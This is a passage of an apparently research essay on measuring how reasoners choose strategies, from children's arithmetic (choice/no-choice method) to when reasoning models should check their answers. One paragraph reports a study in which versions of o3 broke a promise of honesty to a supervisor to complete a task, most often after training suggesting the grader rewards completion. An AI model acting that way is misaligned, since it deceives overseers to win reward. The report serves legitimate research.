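### The choice/no-choice method

Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, introduced a method of this kind for people. With two strategies, it works as follows:

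1. The solver works through a set of problems and may use either strategy on each one. This shows which strategies the solver uses, and how often.
2. The solver works through the same problems, or closely matched ones, using only the first strategy.
3. The solver works through them again using only the second strategy. Every solver has now used both strategies on every kind of problem, so neither strategy benefits from easier problems or abler solvers.
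4. The researcher looks at whether the solver's free choices favored the strategy that worked better for that solver in steps 2 and 3.

Siegler and Lemaire ran three experiments in which 20- and 70-year-olds solved multidigit multiplication problems mentally, with a calculator, or with pencil and paper. The experiments tested the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model, which holds that people choose a strategy according to how well it has worked before. In this model, people combine their experience with all problems, with problems that share a feature, and with the specific problem they are solving, and how much each counts depends on how familiar the problem is (Fagginger Auer, 2016, *Solving multiplication and division problems*).

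The results supported the model. Differences in speed and accuracy between the strategies best predicted how often people chose each one on a given problem, and features of the problems had a separate influence. Both age groups also performed better when they could choose a strategy.

The first of these results depends on the imposed conditions, because if the researchers had measured the calculator's accuracy only on problems where people chose to use it, the figure would have depended on those choices and couldn't have explained them. The good result for older people did not hold in *Adults' age-related differences in adaptivity of strategy choices* (2004), where older adults chose less adaptively than young ones when estimating products such as 43 × 78.

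Fagginger Auer's study shows how large the selection problem can be in real data. It tested 162 Dutch sixth graders on eight division problems, such as 47 ÷ 2 and 308 ÷ 14, in three versions of similar difficulty. The children chose whether to write down their calculations in the first version, solved the second without writing, and wrote out calculations for every problem in the third.

| | Mental | Written | Difference |
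|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when children chose | 60% | 66% | Written 6 points higher |
| Accuracy when imposed | 53% | 66% | Written 13 points higher |
| Average time when children chose | 27 seconds | 59 seconds | Mental 32 seconds faster |
| Average time when imposed | 46 seconds | 52 seconds | Mental 6 seconds faster |

When the children chose their strategies freely, mental calculation looked much better than it was. Its disadvantage in accuracy appeared half as large, and its advantage in speed five times as large. This was partly because the children used it more often on easier problems. They used it on 56 percent of problems like 47 ÷ 2 but on only 18 percent of those like 308 ÷ 14.

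When children were told which strategy to use, written calculation helped weaker students more than stronger ones. Accuracy was 36 percent with mental calculation and 56 percent with written calculation among children below the national median in mathematics, compared with 68 and 74 percent among those above it. Researchers would therefore have to measure the value of checking separately for each model, and for each saved version of a model in training.

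### Objections to the method

Each strategy needs its own condition, so researchers usually allow only two or three. Caviola and colleagues point out that the best strategy for a problem may not be among them. Researchers can try to avoid this by using broad categories, but a broad category can contain several strategies, a criticism Fagginger Auer takes from *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* (Luwel, Onghena and colleagues, 2009). In the division study, "mental calculation" covered repeated subtraction, simplifying the problem and three other approaches, so the 13-point gap is a difference between two mixtures of strategies.

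Fagginger Auer replies that the mixtures were still worth comparing, because their accuracy differed so much and because division scores in the Netherlands had fallen as children shifted from written to mental work. Schools there also teach different methods, so researchers could not have required every child to use the same one. Caviola and colleagues prefer to let children choose from a longer list of strategies. This shows more accurately what children do, but it brings back the selection problem unless researchers also impose the strategies, as some studies have done.

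A more worrying objection is that people may carry out an imposed strategy differently from one they have chosen. A child who normally writes everything down has had little practice at working without paper. The division study partly tests this. Children got 66 percent right on problems where they had chosen to write, and 68 percent on matching problems where they had to write. They also used much the same mix of written methods. So the requirement doesn't seem to have disrupted their written work. But this is little evidence about mental calculation, which most of the children rarely or never chose.

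Researchers sometimes want to measure the difference between imposed and chosen use. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* (2006) identified a group of "perfectionists", who successfully recalled answers much less often when they had a choice than when they had to rely on recall. A test that only measured their free choices would have underestimated their memory.

People also carry habits from one condition into the next. In *Strategy Repetition in Young and Older Adults*, Lemaire and Leclere asked adults to estimate products such as 47 × 86 by rounding both numbers down or both up. Both young and older adults repeated a strategy on consecutive problems more often than chance would predict. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes writing out every calculation may well keep doing so once they can choose again.

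The usual remedy is to put the free condition first and vary the order of the others, as Fagginger Auer did. But then children always start the free condition with the least practice. Children who chose to write took 59 seconds per problem, and 54 seconds on matching problems when they had to write. Practice may explain the difference, or the children may have saved time by not having to decide.

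Finally, a child normally solves each problem only once in each condition, so one careless slip can make the better strategy look like the worse one. Luwel and colleagues recommend averaging over many problems, which gives steadier results, but Fagginger Auer objects that this treats quite different problems as interchangeable.

### Free, required and forbidden checking

Several of these difficulties disappear with a language model. If each problem starts a new conversation, nothing carries over from earlier problems. The model can attempt the same problem in every condition, whereas children need matched versions. It can also attempt each problem 50 times, which gives an estimate for each problem as well as for the average.

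But it is harder to make sure that a model uses the strategy. An experimenter can take away a child's pencil, but can't be certain that a model hasn't checked a result, since it may do so while solving the problem or without writing anything down. In practice, forbidding checks has to mean that the trace contains no separate check.

The simplest way to impose a strategy is through the prompt. One version tells the model to check its answer before replying, another tells it to give the first answer it reaches, and a third doesn't mention checking. This works with any model, but the model reads the instruction before it starts solving. A model told to check later may write out its first solution more fully so that there is something to check. Accuracy would then rise even if the check did nothing. A fourth prompt that asks for careful, complete working but no check would help separate the effect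 of fuller working from the effect of checking.

Prefilled text avoids this problem. The researcher lets the model work freely until it reaches a first answer, then copies the trace and continues it in two ways. One copy gets an added line such as "Let me substitute this back into the equation". The other gets the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer. Both copies have the same first solution, so any difference must come from what follows.

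The added words can still do more than start a check. "Wait, is that right?" may suggest to the model that somebody has found a mistake, and it may then abandon a correct answer. A researcher should therefore count the right answers that the check spoils as well as the wrong ones it repairs. Suppose 60 of 100 first answers are right. If the check repairs 12 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, accuracy rises by nine percentage points. With a more alarming phrase, the model might repair 15 and spoil 12, for a gain of only three points. Adding a neutral line, such as "Let me write the result clearly", to a third copy would show how much any interruption matters. The method also requires a model whose trace researchers can edit, which excludes many commercial models.

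Steering changes the model's activations directly. The researcher averages them over passages where the model checks and over passages where it doesn't, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction v. While the model writes, the researcher changes its activations h to

h(new) = h + α × v

A positive α should make checking more likely and a negative one less likely. Steering gives the model no instruction to react to, and the pressure can be adjusted by changing α. But v contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of passages. If checks usually come after difficult calculations and begin with "wait", v may also encode difficulty or hesitation. A large α can also damage the model's writing in general. Two sensible controls are to add a random direction of the same size and to test the steered model on tasks where checking can't help, such as copying a list.

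The three methods disturb a model in different ways, so similar results from all of them would be good evidence that a gain comes from the strategy itself. If a required check adds ten points on hard problems whether the researcher uses a prompt, prefilled text or steering, the gain probably comes from the check. If it adds ten points with a prompt but only two with prefilled text, most of the prompt's gain probably came from a change in how the model solved the problem.

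Results from the children who wrote by choice and then by requirement suggest another test. A researcher can take the problems that a model checks on nearly every free run and measure its accuracy on them when checking is required. Accuracy should be about the same as on the free runs. If it is much lower, the required checks are worse than the ones the model chooses to make. Problems that the model checks only occasionally would not work for this test, because it may be checking only the runs that went badly.

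### When a model does not comply

To confirm that the conditions differed as intended, researchers can label the checks in every condition and plant errors to see whether a required check ever finds any. Some runs will usually break the rule, but discarding them would bring back the selection problem.

Suppose the model in the first example obeys the ban on checking when a problem is easy but still checks half of the hard problems. If the researcher discards the runs that broke the ban, the forbidden condition has 50 easy and 25 hard problems left, and the model gets 76.7 percent of them right. Checking then seems to add less than two points, when it really adds 11, because the model's choices about when to check have affected which problems are counted.

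Keeping every run gives 72.5 percent in the forbidden condition and a benefit of six points. That is closer but still too small, because the ban only partly worked. The researcher can correct for this within each level of difficulty:

value of a check = difference in accuracy / difference in checking rate

On hard problems, accuracy is 60 percent when the model must check its answer and 50 percent when it must not. The model always checks in the first condition, but it also checks half the time in the second. Dividing the difference in accuracy by the difference in checking rates (0.10 / 0.50) gives the value of a check, which is 20 percentage points.

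Economists and medical researchers use the same calculation, called instrumental variables, when people don't follow their assigned treatment. It assumes that the ban affects accuracy only by changing whether the model checks, so a ban that also made the model solve more carefully would bias the estimate. The estimate also covers only the runs in which the ban changed whether the model checked. If the model disobeys the ban when checking would help most, the average value of checking across all runs is higher than the estimate.

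### What researchers have imposed on models so far

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to comparing free, required and forbidden checking. It contrasts linear reasoning, which goes straight to an answer, with backtracking, in which a model reconsiders and verifies its steps. The researchers imposed one or the other by setting the first word of the reasoning trace. They used small models that had learned to reason from the output of larger DeepSeek models.

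When a trace began with "Okay" or "Alright", the models consistently backtracked, wrote much more and did better on mathematics benchmarks. Changing only the opening shifted accuracy by up to 20 percent and length by a factor of up to 5.8. The researchers then tested two kinds of question that call for opposite strategies, and the models chose poorly on both when left to choose for themselves.

On sums in an unfamiliar number system, the models mostly reasoned linearly, and making them backtrack improved performance by up to 60 percent. One question asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6. Without being made to backtrack, one model answered 116. When its response began with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10 and added them, added them again in base 7, compared the results and correctly answered 146.

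On questions about capital cities, the models tended to reason at length, though short linear answers did better. When asked for the capital of Greece, one model answered Athens if its trace began with "The", but reasoned its way to the wrong answer, Thessaloniki, if the trace began with "Okay".

A benchmark that mixed the two kinds of question could have shown no average benefit from either strategy, even though each was clearly better for one kind. The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from checking. After "Okay", the model that answered 146 also used a second method and wrote far more, and either of these might have been enough to produce the benefit. These models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may choose strategies better.

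Zhang and colleagues are more explicit about compliance. They described four strategies for logic puzzles in the prompt, such as making an assumption and following its consequences, and read 100 responses per prompt to see whether two of their models used them. Compliance ranged from 32 to 99 percent. The model with the highest compliance already used that strategy in 88 percent of responses without being told to, so the instruction raised its use by only 11 percentage points. Compliance was lowest for combining several statements into one conclusion, but the instruction raised the use of that strategy from 2 to 32 percent.

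On puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 47.2 percent when it chose its own strategy and between 45.1 and 49.0 percent with an imposed strategy. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model can't select the best strategy by itself. Another possible explanation is that the conditions were too similar. If a model follows an imposed strategy in only a third of its responses, its score mostly reflects what it did in the other two thirds.

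They also calculated how well Phi-4 would do if it always picked the right strategy, counting a puzzle as solved when at least one of the four prompts led to a correct answer. The result was 82.9 percent, but some or all of the apparent room for better selection could come from giving the model four attempts at each puzzle. If every puzzle were equally hard and each attempt independently had a 47 percent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed on 1 − 0.53⁴, or 92 percent, of puzzles, even if the choice of strategy made no difference. Measuring the value of selection would require comparing four different prompts with four attempts at the same prompt.

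In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) separate how often a strategy appears in successful solutions from how well it works when given to a model. They extracted the strategies from one human solution and one model solution to each of 4,895 competition problems. They then gave two models one strategy at a time as a hint and recorded whether the models solved the problem. They define a strategy's executability as the chance of success with that hint.

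The common strategies were often not the ones that worked best as hints. For example, arguments from similar triangles were rarer in models' solutions, but helped more reliably when they came from people's solutions. In a wider comparison, more capable models had a smaller mismatch between a strategy's frequency and its success. On a measure where 0 means no mismatch, a small DeepSeek model scored 0.238 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.173.

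Liang and colleagues also used their measurements to choose hints for new problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model Qwen3-8B scored 67.3 percent without hints, 68.0 percent with hints chosen for their similarity to the problem, and 74.0 percent with hints chosen mainly for their estimated success. This is promising, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between the last two scores is nine correct answers out of 150 over five runs.

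Executability measures the value of a hint, which may differ from the value of the strategy, because a model can succeed after a hint without following it. To address this, Liang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge whether solutions to 100 problems used the suggested strategies, and found that correct solutions used them more often than incorrect ones. But the judge could count a strategy as used only if it contributed to a valid solution, so correct solutions were bound to score higher. Judging strategy use with the final answer hidden would be more informative.

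A hint can also give away part of the solution. One problem asks for the first number above 2013 at which a certain count is odd. One of the hints was that this often happens at numbers one less than a power of 2. The first such number above 2013 is 2047, which is the answer. A model that does better with this hint has received a fact as well as a strategy. The same could happen with required checks. Telling a model to "check your answer by substitution" only imposes a strategy, but telling it to "check the minus sign in the second line" also reveals where the mistake is.

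## What makes a choice of strategy appropriate?

Once researchers have measured what a check adds on each kind of problem, they need a standard for judging whether a model checks the right ones. Children are a good place to start, because they choose well long before they can explain what makes a choice good. Four- and five-year-olds usually answer 2 + 2 from memory but count to solve 4 + 3. In Siegler's data, reproduced in a Macmillan textbook, the more errors children make on a problem, the more often they use a visible strategy such as counting on their fingers.

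### Choosing well without deliberating

A child does not need to judge how hard a problem is to choose an appropriate strategy for it. Siegler showed this in 1988 with a computer simulation that extends one he and Shrager built in 1984.

The simulation records how fast and how accurate each strategy has been, both on each problem and overall. These records determine the strategy's strength, and stronger strategies are more likely to be chosen:

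chance of choosing a strategy = its strength / total strength of all strategies

If recall has a strength of 2 on a problem and two ways of counting have a strength of 1 each, the simulation tries recall half the time. On a new problem, it uses only the overall records.

Trying to recall an answer doesn't always produce one. The simulation associates each problem with several possible answers, right and wrong, and picks one with probability proportional to the strength of its association. It gives that answer only if the association is stronger than a threshold, the confidence criterion. Otherwise it chooses a strategy again, and repeats this process until it has an answer.

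For 2 + 1, the association with 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00, so the simulation retrieves 3 on 80 percent of tries. If the criterion is, say, 0.5, it states that answer because 0.80 is above the criterion. For 3 + 5, the strength is spread over several answers, and if none of them reaches 0.5, the simulation always ends up counting. It therefore answers easy problems from memory and hard ones by counting, without ever rating their difficulty.

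The simulation also learns which way of counting suits which problem. Kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy (counting up from the larger number) much more often on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they more often count from one. Min always takes fewer steps, but young children find it harder to count on from a number like 5 than to count from one. Suppose each step takes 0.5 seconds and goes wrong 2 percent of the time when a child counts from one, but takes 1.2 seconds and goes wrong 5 percent of the time when the child counts on from a larger number.

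| Problem | Strategy | Steps | Time | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | Min | 1 | 1.2 seconds | 95% |
| 9 + 1 | Counting from one | 10 | 5 seconds | 82% |
| 5 + 5 | Min | 5 | 6 seconds | 77% |
| 5 + 5 | Counting from one | 10 | 5 seconds | 82% |

With these numbers, min is better on 9 + 1, and counting from one is better on 5 + 5. A simulation that tracks speed and accuracy will come to favor each strategy on the problems where it works better. Later it will answer both problems from memory, because every correct count strengthens the association between the problem and the right answer. Siegler notes that, ironically, children who count more accurately stop counting sooner.

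Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever has worked, so a reasoning model could similarly learn when to check, without being able to explain its choices. But Siegler's simulation also records speed, which a plain 1-or-0 reward does not measure.

### Value minus cost

Siegler's model explains how children come to choose well, but it doesn't define the best choice. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, offer a definition. Rational metareasoning treats the choice of how to think as a decision with its own benefits and costs. The best strategy for a problem is the one with the highest

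value = expected value of the result − (cost per second × expected time)

Suppose a right answer is worth 100 seconds of a child's time. A strategy that takes ten seconds and is right 95 percent of the time is then worth 95 − 10 = 85 seconds. One that takes two seconds and is right 80 percent of the time is worth 80 − 2 = 78, so the slower strategy is better. If a right answer is worth only 20 seconds, the values are 19 − 10 = 9 and 16 − 2 = 14, and the quick strategy is better.

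Working this out in full for every problem would often take longer than solving the problem. It could also lead to an infinite regress, because people would have to decide how long to spend deciding. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people instead learn to predict how accurate and how slow each strategy will be from visible features of the problem, such as the length of a list. People then mostly choose the strategy they predict will work best, but sometimes try one they are less sure about.

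Siegler and Shrager's later model, from 1998, also learns which strategies suit which problems, but someone has to group the problems into types beforehand. Lieder and Griffiths compared the two theories by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick when a list is short or nearly in order, but very slow when it is long and nearly reversed. Merge sort takes about the same time regardless of the list's order. They had already required one group of 100 other people to use cocktail sort and another group of 100 to use merge sort, which showed how long each method took, much as the no-choice conditions do in studies of children.

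After 11 practice lists, participants said which method they would use for each of 18 new lists. They chose merge sort for 82 percent of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was faster. They chose it for 30 percent of the long, nearly sorted lists and 27 percent of the short ones, where it was slower. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so someone who had learned only which method was better on average would have kept choosing cocktail sort.

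In another experiment, 100 participants each made 100 decisions about which of two companies should get a loan. The right approach was to weigh all the companies' ratings on half of the decisions and to follow the single most reliable rating on the other half. The two approaches always led to opposite decisions, so using either one throughout would have been right half the time. Participants' decisions matched the appropriate approach 76.2 percent of the time, rising from 70.4 percent in the first ten decisions to 80.4 percent in the last ten.

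The evidence that people learn from features is good but not conclusive. Lieder and Griffiths concede that participants in the loan experiment may have used a third approach that works on both kinds of problem. Siegler and Shrager's model reproduced the development of children's addition about as well as Lieder and Griffiths's model did. In an older experiment on investment choices, where the same strategy was best throughout, simpler models fitted people's choices better. But value minus cost can serve as a standard even if people don't learn the way Lieder and Griffiths propose.

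### A rule for checking

The same reasoning gives a rule for when a model should check a draft answer. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the draft is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check repairs a wrong draft.
- f is the chance that a check spoils a right draft.
- V is the value of a right answer.
- c is the cost of the check.

Without a check, the expected value is V(1 − p). With one, the answer ends up right if the draft was right and the check left it alone, or if the draft was wrong and the check repaired it. The expected value is then V[(1 − p)(1 − f) + pd] − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that the model should check when

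V[pd − (1 − p)f] > c

The part in brackets is the expected gain in accuracy. In the invented test from the previous section, the model gets 40 percent of hard problems right without a check and 60 percent with one. This would happen if a check corrected 40 percent of the wrong drafts and spoiled 10 percent of the right ones, because 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 is 0.20. On easy problems, accuracy rises from 95 to 97 percent, as it would if a check corrected three of every five wrong drafts and spoiled one of every 95 right ones.

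So a check on a hard problem is worthwhile if the effort it takes amounts to less than 20 percent of the value of a right answer, and a check on an easy one if it amounts to less than 2 percent. If it amounts to 3 percent, the model should check only the hard problems.

Solving the rule for p gives the chance of error above which a check is worthwhile:

p > (f + c/V) / (d + f)

Even if checking took no compute, a model shouldn't check a draft that is very likely to be right, unless its checks never introduce errors. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold for checks that take no compute and apply it to questions about financial reports. They broke each answer into the facts it had to state. When three open-weight models checked every draft against the evidence and revised it, they recovered 8.1 percent of the facts that had been missing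 or wrong, but damaged 6.7 percent of the facts that had been right. At these average rates, a check helps only if more than 6.7 / (8.1 + 6.7), or 45 percent, of the facts in a draft are missing or wrong.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rates depend on the task. Models answered a question and then reconsidered their answer without outside help. One task was to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula came out true, which is hard to do but easy to check. On that task, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 74 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it repaired 20 percent and spoiled 38 percent. At those rates, reconsidering raises accuracy only if more than 66 percent of the first answers are wrong. The actual share was 65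 percent, so accuracy fell slightly, from 35 to 34.5 percent.

To apply the rule, a model also has to estimate p, which takes extra computation. Guo and colleagues built a system that inspects each draft, estimates how much of it is wrong, and makes a targeted repair only if the estimate is above the threshold. It damaged only 2.1 percent of the right facts and recovered 14.6 percent of the others. But it had to inspect every draft, and it used 56 percent more tokens than simply checking everything once. The threshold accounted for only part of the improvement, because the system also limited what a repair could change.

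*MetaCtrl* (2026) applies Lieder and Griffiths' idea to reasoning models and describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning. Under the rule, a model overthinks when it makes a check that takes more effort than the expected benefit justifies, so a check that is worthwhile in a calculation for a bridge may be overthinking in a casual conversation.

The rule undervalues checking when warnings matter. It assigns no value to a check that leaves the answer unchanged, but such a check may help the model decide whether to attach a warning.

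### Scoring a model's choices

In the invented test, the model checks 10 easy and 40 hard problems when it is free to choose, and scores 75.7 percent. To judge these choices, one can compare them with two other ways of making 50 checks. Checking 25 easy and 25 hard problems, as a model choosing at random would on average, gives 73.0 percent. Checking only the hard problems gives 77.5 percent, the best possible result if one knows only whether a problem is easy or hard. The adaptivity score is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the model achieves:

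adaptivity = (75.7 − 73.0) / (77.5 − 73.0) = 0.60

A score of 0 means the model chose no better than chance, and 1 means it made the best use of its checks. A negative score means it tended to check the wrong problems. In the loan experiment, using either approach throughout would match half the time, so the same calculation gives people a score of (76.2 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.52.

The score compares ways of making the same number of checks, so it can't show whether that number is sensible. The table subtracts a penalty for each check from accuracy, using penalties of 3 percent and 0.2 percent of the value of a right answer.

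| Policy | Checks | Accuracy | Net score, 3% cost | Net score, 0.2% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Check at random | 50 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Free choice | 50 | 75.7 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Check hard problems only | 50 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| Check everything | 100 | 78.5 | 75.5 | 78.3 |

The model's adaptivity is 0.60 whether checks take a lot of compute or a little, but its main fault differs. It checks some of the wrong problems if checks take a lot of compute, and too few problems if they take little.

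The score also doesn't depend on how much the checks help. If each check gained only a tenth as much, the model would still score 0.60, but its good choices would be worth 0.27 points instead of 2.7. A model can therefore become more adaptive during training while the benefit of its checks shrinks to almost nothing.

A score can be greater than 1 because the best policy in the comparison uses only the labels "easy" and "hard". If the model could detect which of its drafts were wrong and checked only those, it would score 81 percent with about 33 checks. The same number of checks would give about 71 percent if spread at random and about 74 percent if used only on hard problems, so the model's adaptivity would be more than 3. That score would reflect a real ability, and the comparison policy could account for some of it if the problems were grouped more finely, for example by how often the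 model's first answer is right.

The score means very little for a model that checks nearly everything. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that carry out tasks through a computer's command line, and found that they checked a completed solution 99.5 percent of the time on average. If the model in the example checked 99 of its 100 problems, its score would depend entirely on the one it skipped. The score would be 1 if that problem was easy and −1 if it was hard, even though the model's accuracy would differ by less than 0.2 points between the two cases.

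Even at moderate rates of checking, the score requires a lot of data. With one attempt at each of the 100 problems, the model's accuracy would typically vary by about four points from run to run, nearly as much as the 4.5-point gap between random and best choice. With 100 attempts at each problem, the variation would fall to about 0.4 points.

### Whose costs count

The rule doesn't specify whose V and c to use. A developer pays for the computation, a user waits for the answer and suffers if it is wrong, and a grader gives the reward during training. The four invented cases below use the same model and the same problems.

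| Who judges the choice | Cost of a check, relative to the value of a right answer | What the model should check |
|---|---|---|
| A grader that rewards right answers and ignores length | 0 | Everything |
| A grader that also takes off 0.05 points per check | 0.05 | Hard problems |
| A user settling a friendly argument, who hates to wait | 0.4 | Nothing |
| A user about to pay a large invoice | 0.001 | Everything |

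A developer can include a penalty for computation in the reward. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, review a 2024 method that rewards a model's reasoning for how much it raises the probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for each token. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones. But the developer sets the penalty, and a single penalty can't suit both users in the table. A model could make the choices that maximize its reward and still check too little for the user with the invoice.

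The model could do better if it adjusted to what each user says is at stake. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, found little sign that models do this when they must divide tokens among several questions. They gave seven reasoning models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each exam showed how many points every question was worth and set one token limit for the whole exam.

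In the exams with 20 questions, the correlation between a question's point value and the tokens a model used on it was only 0.11. The correlation with the question's position was −0.48, so models tended to use more tokens on earlier questions. In a version where harder questions were worth fewer points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hard questions came first than when the easy ones did. When told to plan their effort, models spread it more evenly but didn't put more into valuable questions. The study measured effort of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether models would check a single answer more carefully if they knew it was important.

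Training may also lead a model to follow the grader's standard in particular. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and other copies on documents stating the reverse. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise to be honest with its supervisor or break it to complete the task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent after training on those in which the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

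The study didn't test checking, but a model that follows its grader this closely might check more carefully where it expects a grader to care. Its adaptivity score on a graded test would then overstate how well it chooses for users. Researchers should therefore state whose values a score uses, and it would be worth calculating the score once with the grader's values and once with the user's.

### A change of strategy that looks rational

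*Are More Tokens Rational?*, by Hu, Roshan and Varma, tests whether models use effort sensibly even when training doesn't penalize them for it. Each puzzle lists several variables that can be on or off and shows the outcomes of a series of trials. The model has to find the two variables that determine the outcome by a known rule, for example that the outcome is positive only when both are on.

The model can find the pair of variables that fits the trials in two main ways. In permutation, it tests one pair at a time against the trials. In elimination, it takes one trial at a time and rules out every pair that doesn't fit. Elimination requires the model to keep track of all the remaining pairs, while permutation requires it to keep track of only the pair it is testing.

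Hu, Roshan and Varma made 3,000 puzzles with ten different rules, between 3 and 16 variables, and up to five trials more than the minimum needed. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen3 model, and a counterpart of each without the same training in reasoning. Another language model labeled the strategy in each response. Its labels matched human labels on 86 percent of a sample of 100 responses, with a kappa of 0.76.

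The models mostly used permutation on puzzles with three variables, which have only three pairs to test, and shifted toward elimination as the number of variables grew to 16, which gives 120 pairs. The number of pairs and the number of trials together predicted the strategy with a pseudo R-squared of 0.16. This statistic compares the predictions with a baseline that assumes the same rate of elimination for every puzzle, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The shift is real, but most of the variation in strategy comes from something other than these two factors.

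Puzzles with XOR and XNOR rules were an exception. Under XOR, the outcome is positive when exactly one of the two variables is on, and under XNOR, it is positive when both are on or both are off. On these puzzles, the DeepSeek models shifted less toward elimination, and the Qwen models hardly used it even when there were many variables. Hu, Roshan and Varma consider this choice sensible because they expect a single trial to rule out fewer pairs under these rules.

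A simple calculation makes that explanation less certain. Ten variables form 45 possible pairs. Suppose five of the variables are on in a trial. If the outcome is positive only when both variables in the right pair are on, a positive trial leaves 10 pairs and a negative one leaves 35. Under XOR, a positive trial leaves 25 and a negative one leaves 20. If every pair is equally likely to be the right one, a trial leaves about 29 pairs on average under the first rule and 23 under XOR. Elimination may still be easier under the first rule, because a model can start with a positive trial and ignore every variable that was off. But this advantage comes from easier bookkeeping, and one would have to measure how much effort it saves a model.

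The study didn't require the models to use either strategy, so it can't show that they were right to switch. Their accuracy can't show this either, because the reasoning models were almost always right whichever rule applied. A better test would make a model use permutation on every puzzle, then elimination on every puzzle, and compare the number of tokens. If elimination began to use fewer tokens at about the size where models start to prefer it, that would be strong evidence of good selection. If it used fewer tokens from four variables on, the models switched too late. They may also have learned to use elimination on large puzzles from human-written solutions, whether or not it saves them any work.

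### How well people choose

Models shouldn't have to choose the best strategy every time to count as adaptive, since people don't always choose it either. The adults in Lemaire and Leclere's estimation study had to pick the better way of rounding for each problem. For 47 × 86, rounding both numbers up is better than rounding both down, because 4,500 is closer than 3,200 to the exact answer, 4,042. But the adults tended to repeat the strategy they had just used. This tendency was stronger after two problems with the same strategy than after one, and stronger in older adults than in young ones, especially on the most difficult problems.

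In the four experiments of *Adults' age-related differences in adaptivity of strategy choices*, older and young adults had similar preferences between the strategies, but older adults chose the one that gave the closest estimate less often. The groups therefore differed more in which problems they used each strategy on than in how often they used it.

But the strategy that gives the closest estimate isn't always the best choice. The older adults were also slower, especially with the harder strategies, so an easier strategy that gave a slightly worse estimate may sometimes have been better for them. A score based only on precision counts every such choice as a mistake.

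*Subtraction by Addition Strategy Use in Children of Varying Mathematical Achievement Level* avoids this problem by using the choice/no-choice method to measure each child's own speed with each strategy. It tested 63 children aged 11 and 12 on problems they could solve by subtracting directly or by adding on from the smaller number, which is convenient for a problem like 712 − 695. Their lessons had covered only direct subtraction, but most of the children also used addition when they could choose, particularly when the two numbers were close together. Their choices suited both the problem and their own speed with each strategy.

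## Do reasoning models lack good strategies or fail to use them?

A solver that rarely uses the best strategy for a problem may be unable to carry it out, or may be able to but not choose it. The strategies it chooses on its own don't show which explanation is right. The remedy is to teach a model how to check a proof if it can't, or when to check one if it can but doesn't. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1960s when they studied how children memorize things.

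### Children who could rehearse but didn't

In 1966, John Flavell and two colleagues showed children a set of pictures and pointed to some of them, one every two seconds. The child then had to point to the same pictures in the same order. Repeating the names ("apple, comb, moon") helps, but the task didn't require speech. On some trials the child first waited 15 seconds in a toy space helmet with the visor down, while an experimenter who had practiced lip-reading watched the child's mouth.

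Flavell tested 20 children in each of three grades. Eighteen of the kindergartners never named a picture during the memory trials, compared with eight of the second graders and three of the fifth graders. Yet nearly all of them could name the pictures when asked. Flavell called this a production deficiency, meaning that a child can use a helpful strategy but doesn't do so unprompted.

Naming one picture is easier than repeating a list, so this result alone doesn't prove that the children could have rehearsed. In a better test, Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967) taught first graders who didn't rehearse to do so, and their recall rose to about the level of children who had rehearsed all along. When the newly taught children could again choose whether to rehearse, many stopped.

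Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, repeated the original experiment with nearly 1,000 children in 17 laboratories. Older children again named the pictures more often, but far more of the youngest did so than in 1966. Only 24 percent of the five-year-olds never named a picture, compared with 90 percent of Flavell's kindergartners. Part of the difference comes from giving each child 16 trials instead of six, and so more chances to name a picture. But the extra trials don't explain why 40 percent of the five-year-olds named pictures on at least half of their trials, compared with 5 percent in 1966.

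The line between "can't" and "doesn't" is also less sharp than Flavell's term suggests. AuBuchon, Elliott and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed data from 934 of the children and found that how quickly five- to seven-year-olds could name a picture predicted whether they named pictures spontaneously. When Elliott and colleagues told children to say the names aloud, many struggled to keep pace, and some did it only with reminders. For a child who names pictures slowly, rehearsal may take more effort than it is worth, which would make not rehearsing a reasonable choice.

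### Children who used a strategy and gained little

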